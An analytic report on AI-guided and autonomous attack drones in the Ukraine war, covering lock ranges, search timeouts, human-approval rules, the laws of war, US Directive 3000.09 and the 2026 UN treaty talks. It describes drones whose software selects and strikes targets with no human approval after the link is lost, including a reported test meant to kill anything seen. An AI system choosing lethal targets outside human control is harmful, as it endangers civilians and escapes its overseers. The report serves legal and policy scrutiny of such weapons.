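A maximum lock range keeps the drone from starting an attack too far away, which usually limits how long the attack takes. The table assumes that the drone flies at 20 metres a second towards a stationary target, which is reasonable because The Fourth Law's FPV drone has a top speed of 80 km/h, or about 22 metres a second. The walker moves at 1.4 metres a second and the car at 40 km/h.

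| Distance or flight | Time | Walker covers | Car covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m, early Underdog | 20 seconds | 28 m | 220 m |
| 1,000 m, longest reported for TFL-1 | 50 seconds | 70 m | 560 m |
| 2,000 m, later Underdog | 100 seconds | 140 m | 1.1 km |
| Reported flight near Chasiv Yar | about 10 minutes | 840 m | 6.7 km |

The increase in Underdog's lock range multiplied the longest possible time between the pilot's decision and the strike by five, from 20 seconds to 100. In 20 seconds, a person could come out of a nearby house and reach the target, but in 100 seconds, someone the pilot could not have seen in the close-up could reach it, and a car could arrive from another village.

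A longer range also gives the pilot more time to notice a mistake and turn away, as long as the link holds. The Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN cite a study by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research which found that human control depends on much more than a cancel button, including the operator's training, the quality of the display and the time available to decide. An extra 80 seconds could help a pilot who still has video, but once jamming has cut the link, it only means that the drone is acting on an older decision.

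A limit on lock range does not cap the length of a chase if the target is moving away, because the limit applies only when the pilot starts the lock. Suppose a drone flying at 20 metres a second locks onto a truck 2,000 metres ahead that is driving away at 10 metres a second. The gap closes at 10 metres a second, so the drone takes 200 seconds to reach the truck, 2 km from where the pilot marked it. A lock timeout of 100 seconds would end that chase halfway through.

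The ten-minute flight reported near Chasiv Yar seems long, since a drone flying at 20 metres a second would cover 3 to 5 km in about two and a half to four minutes. The drones may have flown more slowly or taken an indirect route, or Kokhanovskyy may have given a loose estimate that included some of the search.

An Underdog pilot looks at the target just before the dive begins, but in the 2024 test, time was counted from the last observation of the area. If that observation was 20 minutes old at launch, a 10-minute flight would have made it 30 minutes old before the search began.

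### Why a battery is a poor timer

An electric drone can search only as long as its battery lasts. Chivers reports that many of the AI-enhanced drones in the war have short battery lives and brief flights. But this limit comes from the equipment, and it applies whether or not anyone has judged the resulting search time to be safe.

The V2U can fly for up to an hour, so if it took 20 minutes to reach a village, it could have up to 40 minutes left to look for a target. A person could walk more than 3 km in that time. Cold weather or a headwind would shorten the search, and a better battery would lengthen it without anyone deciding that a longer search was acceptable.

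A drone with a flat battery also comes down wherever it is. A search timeout could stop it earlier, while it still had enough power to leave an inhabited area. The seven V2Us above Velykyi Burluk reportedly circled before they dived, but none of the accounts gives the time they spent circling or a rule that would have limited it.

### Where to set a limit

Operators and makers have not publicly said how long their drones may hold a lock or keep searching, so any account of how they set these limits has to rely on their incentives. A timeout could start when the pilot chooses the target or when the camera last sees it.

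A time limit that starts at the last clear view of the target mainly reduces the risk of hitting the wrong vehicle. If smoke hides a truck for eight seconds, a five-second limit wastes the drone, even though the truck may reappear in almost the same place. A one-minute limit would save that attack but give the software much longer to settle on another vehicle. Better recognition makes a longer limit safer only if it can tell the chosen truck from similar ones.

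A time limit that starts at the pilot's decision to attack accounts for changes around the target, such as a truck driving from an empty road into a market. A limit that starts when the drone loses sight of its target would never begin if the drone kept the truck in view the whole way. A drone could have both limits, so that a brief puff of smoke would not end the attack but a long chase would.

If the time limit is too short, the army can see that it has wasted a drone. The Fourth Law's guided FPV was listed at about $480, and the crew may have risked revealing its position to launch it. Commanders therefore have a reason to prefer long limits or none, just as they have a reason to accept a low recognition threshold, unless the drone might also hit their own soldiers.

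In InternetUA's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), the military expert Oleksandr Kovalenko warns that a drone sent to fly 200 km by itself could develop an error on the way and threaten friendly troops or civilians. At 20 metres a second, that flight would take nearly three hours. He expects operators to remain necessary, partly because they can bring a drone to the target's area and leave only the search and identification to the software. Even without a timer, that would remove most of the unsupervised flight, but the drone would still need a rule for how long it could search after losing contact with its operator.

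## Who must approve a strike: Ukraine's rule and international law

Ukrainian officials have said far more about who decides on a strike than about how long a drone may search for a target. In its September 2026 account of testing guidance modules, the defence ministry repeated their position that a human still makes the decision to strike. That statement describes a practice but does not specify what an order or a law forbids.

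Other sources report an actual ban but differ on what it prohibits. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine prohibits using AI in the final stage of "target interception". UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, from August 2026, reports that the defence ministry bans fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stages of interception. The industry sources who spoke to New Scientist said the ban covers only attacks on people.

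None of these accounts quotes the rule or gives its date or signatory, and no text of it appears to be public. The same UNITED24 Media article says that Ukraine has no official policy or framework on deploying autonomous weapons. Both statements can be true if the rule is an internal instruction or a condition in the ministry's contracts. CSIS found no Ukrainian law or policy defining autonomy in March 2025, which fits this explanation. The ministry could change such an instruction without announcing it, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a particular test had broken it.

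### Which version fits what units do

Taken literally, a ban on AI in the final stage of an attack would outlaw much of terminal guidance. The ministry can't mean that, because it tests modules that steer the drone while the pilot's hands are off the controls, and units earn an extra point for each confirmed kill with a guided drone. A simple pixel tracker might fall outside the ban because it isn't AI, but The Fourth Law's module reportedly uses a neural network during the dive, and Ukraine buys drones that carry it.

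The ministry might instead require a person to check the target during the final stage. An Underdog pilot who starts a lock from 2,000 metres makes that check about 100 seconds before impact, which would satisfy the rule if the final stage begins with the lock. If the rule requires another check just before impact, the pilot needs a working link when jamming is most likely to have cut it, and the module loses most of its purpose.

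The word "interception" suggests that the ministry may instead have written the rule for interceptor drones, which shoot down other aircraft. Kokhanovskyy's planned interceptors, which need a person only for the last step, would fit such a rule. But it would be odd to require more human control over attacks on drones than over attacks on trucks.

Ukrainian practice best fits a rule that a person must choose the specific target before software takes over. Underdog, Bumblebee and TFL-1 all work that way. So does a middle strike on a radar that a planner picked before launch, or on a truck that an Azov operator approved on the screen. A drone that flies to a target grid and selects a truck itself breaks this rule, unless choosing a grid and a target class counts as the human decision. The ministry could argue that it does, since a commander decided to attack trucks on that road. But somebody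 also chose the area for the reported test near Chasiv Yar, so if choosing an area is enough, the rule forbids almost nothing.

A ban covering only attacks on people would restrict drones less. It would forbid the Chasiv Yar test but could allow drones, perhaps including those Ukraine tested in Crimea, to choose a truck or a missile launcher by themselves. Because trucks have drivers and launchers have crews, the ban would have to mean attacks in which the software looks for people, so it would protect a soldier on foot but not one driving a truck.

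### What officials said during 2026

Official statements moved towards more autonomy for part of the year, but no official has announced a change to the rule. In the spring Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, played down the risks when Kramer put the objections of human rights groups to him. In June officials told reporters that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. That month the ministry described its mid-range drones as having software that designates targets automatically, and did not mention approval in flight. Fedorov disclosed the Crimea tests at the end of July, after his dismissal. In September the ministry again said that a human makes the decision to strike.

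Fedorov was describing tests of a drone that nobody had mass-produced, so his disclosure does not contradict a ban on normal use. The official claim about capability is harder to defend. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine officially does not field systems capable of selecting and engaging targets without human involvement. But the Azov officer told TWZ that his corps' software could do that, and that corps policy kept the decision with the operator. It would be more accurate to say that Ukraine has such systems and normally keeps a person in charge of them.

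### Whether human approval is worth keeping

The military argument for dropping approval rests on jamming and Russia's larger army. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat will use whatever means it can, and that international law will always clash with this to some extent. His prediction is plausible, but it doesn't settle which means are justified. An army fighting for survival still has to decide whether a given drone helps enough to justify its errors.

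Hoskins also doubts the safeguard itself, calling the human-in-the-loop argument "nonsensical" because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the software's speed and authority. He says everyone is happy when an operator agrees with the software and it is right, but little changes when the operator disagrees and is right. Operators presumably fear most that they will overrule the software and let a real target escape.

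This criticism applies most strongly to an operator who approves boxes that software has drawn around vehicles, especially when several drones arrive at once. It applies less to the basic pixel lock, where the pilot has to find the target without the software's help. Even a hurried operator may catch some errors, and an army could measure how many by mixing known civilian vehicles into training footage. If a unit's operators approved most of those vehicles as targets, Hoskins would be right about that unit.

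Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, told the UN talks in March that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control over weapons. A pilot who marked a truck can explain why, but a commander who sent a drone to search a road can explain only why he chose the road, not why the drone hit a particular truck. Supporters of autonomy can answer that the commander should be responsible for whatever the drone hits there. This demanding rule would probably make commanders choose emptier roads, but no army in this war is known to have adopted it.

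Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, worries in Small Wars Journal that if one side fields drones that attack without approval, the other will feel compelled to do the same, and fighting could escalate faster than people can restrain it. Fast escalation matters less in a war that is already at full intensity, but the pressure to imitate is visible in Beskrestnov's complaint that Russia had moved ahead.

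### Distinction when nobody can call the drone back

The laws of war bind both armies, whatever Ukraine's internal rule is. The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to it. The treaty places duties on the people who plan and launch attacks, and it has no separate chapter on drones or AI.

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object counts as a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would give a definite military advantage. An army's supply lorry can qualify, and so can a civilian lorry while it carries ammunition. Soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight are protected from attack.

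When a drone uses a pixel lock, the pilot must distinguish military from civilian targets when placing the cursor. If the lock later slips onto a house, as the Lancet's slipped onto debris, the strike is an accident on the pilot's part because the pilot did not choose to attack the house. The case looks different for a commander who knows that the software often slips and keeps using it near houses.

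A drone that searches by itself can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones only by its target classes, and these can't show what a lorry is carrying or whether a soldier is surrendering. If nobody is watching, the crew needs some reason before launch to believe that everything the drone might attack is a lawful target.

### Proportionality over a longer dive

Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause incidental harm to civilians that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule covers people near a lawful target. Hitting a grocer's lorry by mistake is mainly a problem of distinction and verification, even if the explosion is small.

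Lawyers judge the decision by what the attacker knew or should have known at the time. A pilot with a link to the drone can revise the estimate until the last seconds, but without one the estimate has to cover everything that could reasonably happen before impact. A truck driving towards a market at 40 km/h from half a kilometre away will reach it in 45 seconds, well within the 100 seconds that an Underdog drone may need from its longest range. A pilot who knows the market is there can't assume that the truck will still be on an empty road at impact.

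This is easier with an FPV drone than with an artillery barrage because the drone's warhead is small. But the harm also depends on what the drone hits. Three people died in the petrol-station attack in Zaporizhzhia, even though the drone never reached the propane tanks that were probably its target.

Proportionality is very hard to judge when software chooses among targets. Destroying an ammunition truck brings a much greater military advantage than destroying an empty one, and the number of bystanders changes from street to street. A commander would have to judge beforehand that an attack on any target the software might accept, anywhere in its search area, would be proportionate. That may be possible for radars on a deserted ridge, but on a busy road, a strike on one truck could be proportionate and a strike on the next disproportionate.

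### Precautions before and after launch

The treaty also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

*Target Selection by Machines*, an analysis from West Point's Lieber Institute, breaks the duty to verify a target into four components. A person can complete all four before using the weapon if they have already selected the target, but not if they leave the selection to the machine. National manuals support a demanding view of verification. Norway's requires a planned attack to find "the right person", and the American manual requires confirmation that the object of attack is the intended target.

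The analysis also cites the Karadžić case, in which appeal judges asked what the attacker could reasonably have believed about the specific object attacked. At Borysivka, Lipa and Bober had a belief about a specific warehouse and could give their reasons. A crew that launches a V2U without a modem may have only an expectation about what the drone's software tends to pick, and no belief about any specific vehicle.

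This is a strong objection to onboard search, though states have not applied it to every weapon. Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that landmines and some missile defences have long attacked targets without a person approving each one. An army could argue that putting warning signs around a minefield, or closing a road under a search area, is the feasible equivalent of checking each target. The argument is weaker if the army has done nothing to keep civilians out.

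The duty to cancel an attack is hard to apply to a drone that nobody can recall. But the treaty doesn't forbid every weapon that can't be recalled, since artillery shells can't be either and they are lawful. The better reading is that a crew that will lose the ability to cancel must meet a higher standard in everything it does beforehand.

The duty to take feasible precautions also affects the choice of weapon. Suppose a crew has both a fibre-optic drone and a guided radio drone, and wants to strike a truck near a village. The pilot can steer the fibre-optic drone away at any point before impact, so the crew would need a reason to use the radio drone instead, such as a cable too short for the distance. The duty required less of crews when fibre-optic drones were rare than it does now that they make up 70% of the National Guard's drones.

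### When a drone counts as autonomous

States that want special rules for autonomous weapons first have to define them. Lundgren and Wood quote the US defence department's Directive 3000.09, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself once someone has switched it on, even if an operator can override it.

The main UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. A group of government experts adopted its own definition on 4 September 2026. It covers systems that can identify, choose and attack a target with lethal effect without their operator stepping in. Lundgren and Wood think this definition is far too broad, because a weapon designed to attack only equipment can also kill people, for example when debris from its target falls on an inhabited area.

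Before the group adopted the report, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained for the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function, according to a United Nations transcript. He said a system still counts as autonomous if people give it a class of targets and it decides which objects in that class to attack. He contrasted this with a specific group of targets that the attackers themselves have identified, such as a particular formation.

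A drone that can attack only an object its pilot has marked is probably not an autonomous weapon under this test. A drone that searches a section of road for trucks to attack is one, even though a commander chose the type of target and the road. If a reconnaissance crew found a particular convoy and sent a drone to attack it, the convoy might count as a specific group, but the drone would need some way to tell it from other convoys.

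Because the definition emphasizes what a weapon can do, it would seem to cover the Azov Corps' drones even on flights where an operator approves the target, since their software can reportedly attack without an operator. The approval would then affect whether Ukraine was using an autonomous weapon properly, but not whether the drone counted as one. Ukraine would therefore find it hard to maintain its official claim that it fields no autonomous weapons.

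### The American provision on lost communications

Directive 3000.09 dealt with lost communications more directly than most texts. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that a person has selected. For such weapons on uncrewed aircraft, the original 2012 version required designers to ensure that, if communications were lost, the weapon would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

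The Bumblebee at Borysivka behaved as this provision requires, because it kept to the building its crew had selected. An X-Drone quadcopter that began searching for targets on its own after losing its link would break the provision if its maker had classed it as semi-autonomous. The maker could instead present it as an autonomous weapon, which the directive permits after tougher review. The provision therefore bars a semi-autonomous drone from becoming autonomous when its link fails, but an army can still buy one classed as autonomous from the start.

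Under the 2023 revision, a weapon should also complete its attacks within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with what its commander and operator intend, two limits that recur in this war. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. Once jamming has cut the link, it can't get that input, so the directive in effect requires an automatic abort. The directive doesn't give a numerical limit for time or distance.

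According to Small Wars Journal, the directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Mako thinks this remains unclear, especially under jamming, and wants the department to specify when people may be out of the loop. Sari (2026) notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a second piece of software could not supply the operator's judgment. The directive is internal American policy, so it does not bind Ukraine, and the department can revise it without asking Congress.

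### What the Red Cross wants to forbid

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has proposed stricter limits. In 2023 its president and the UN secretary-general called for a treaty by 2026. NE Herald's *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* reports that they wanted the treaty to limit where, when and for how long autonomous weapons operate, the types of targets they strike and the scale of force they use. They renewed the call in August 2026.

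That month the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed wording for two of the limits. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC found it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. Kokhanovskyy's description of the Chasiv Yar test, "Everything it sees will be killed," comes close to describing such a weapon.

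The other proposal would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. It would exclude objects that are military only because of how they are being used. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to civilian service before the strike, so that a drone relying on an old observation would hit a civilian bus.

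The restriction would greatly change the middle-strike campaign. Software could still choose a radar, an air-defence launcher or, probably, an army truck built to a military design. A person would have to approve any attack on a commercial tanker carrying fuel for the same unit, a warehouse or a petrol station, and only where it was a lawful target. Ukraine and Russia would both have to give up some of the most useful targets for drones that work without a link.

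The rule would do little for people standing beside a tank, so the attacker would still need to limit the time and area.

### The limits in the UN draft

A December 2025 draft of the experts' text, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), included most of the limits that matter for these drones. It called on states to restrict the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out by itself. It also called for a defined perimeter and for use only against military objects. The weapon was not to change its mission significantly without human involvement, which would stop a drone from enlarging its own search area if it found nothing.

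If the link is lost, the draft asked that people be able to deactivate the weapon in good time "and/or" that the weapon be able to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "or", a drone that nobody could recall might comply by carrying a timer that destroys or disables it, which is realistic under jamming.

The draft introduced these measures with the word "should", as examples of how to ensure human control. It used firmer language in a separate prohibition on autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. An order to attack the first warehouse in a certain direction would be hard to reconcile with that prohibition, because the crew could not say which building the drone would hit.

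The July version of the draft had dropped the restriction to objects that are military by nature, according to the ICRC, which still considered the text a strong enough basis for negotiations. The ICRC approved of that version's requirement to test weapons in realistic and varied conditions. A trial without civilian vehicles, like the one Ukraine's ministry described, would poorly meet that requirement for weapons used on roads shared by military and civilian traffic.

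Further changes came in the last week. Austria told a preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found that the final report did not fully reflect the progress made. The December limits are therefore best read as limits states were willing to discuss rather than ones they all accepted.

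According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said in September that it read the adopted text as creating no new legal obligations and not requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also said a weapon could perform autonomous functions within limits a person had authorised earlier. A drone finishing a pixel lock would easily fit that description, and many uses of a search area might too.

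| Text | What the weapon may attack | Time and area | After the link fails | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's reported rule | Unclear; perhaps stricter for people | None reported | None reported | Apparently internal |
| Additional Protocol I | Military objectives and combatants | No fixed limits | Duty to cancel remains, if the crew can | Binds Russia and Ukraine |
| Directive 3000.09 | No fixed list | Must match the commander's and operator's intentions | 2012 text: semi-autonomous weapons may attack only what an operator already selected | Binds the US defence department |
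| ICRC proposals | Objects military by nature; never people | Limits on both in the 2023 appeal | No separate provision in the August wording | None |
| December 2025 UN draft | Military objects | Limited duration and a defined perimeter | Deactivation, self-destruction or both | None; states later changed it |

### The November conference

States met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to turn the experts' text into a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a treaty within a year. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text.

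The proposal failed just before 5 a.m. on 21 November, after an all-night session. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, attributes the failure to Russia. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes it to both Russia and the United States. The convention decides by consensus, so either country could have blocked the proposal alone.

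States agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the agreement a significant achievement but accepted that people could view it pessimistically. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

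A binding text would have come too late for the attacks described so far, and it would have bound only the states that joined it. Russia had told the United Nations preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully covers weapons using AI and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. On that view, a crew that loads the address of a petrol station into a Molniya and launches it with no radio on board could claim to have exercised human control.
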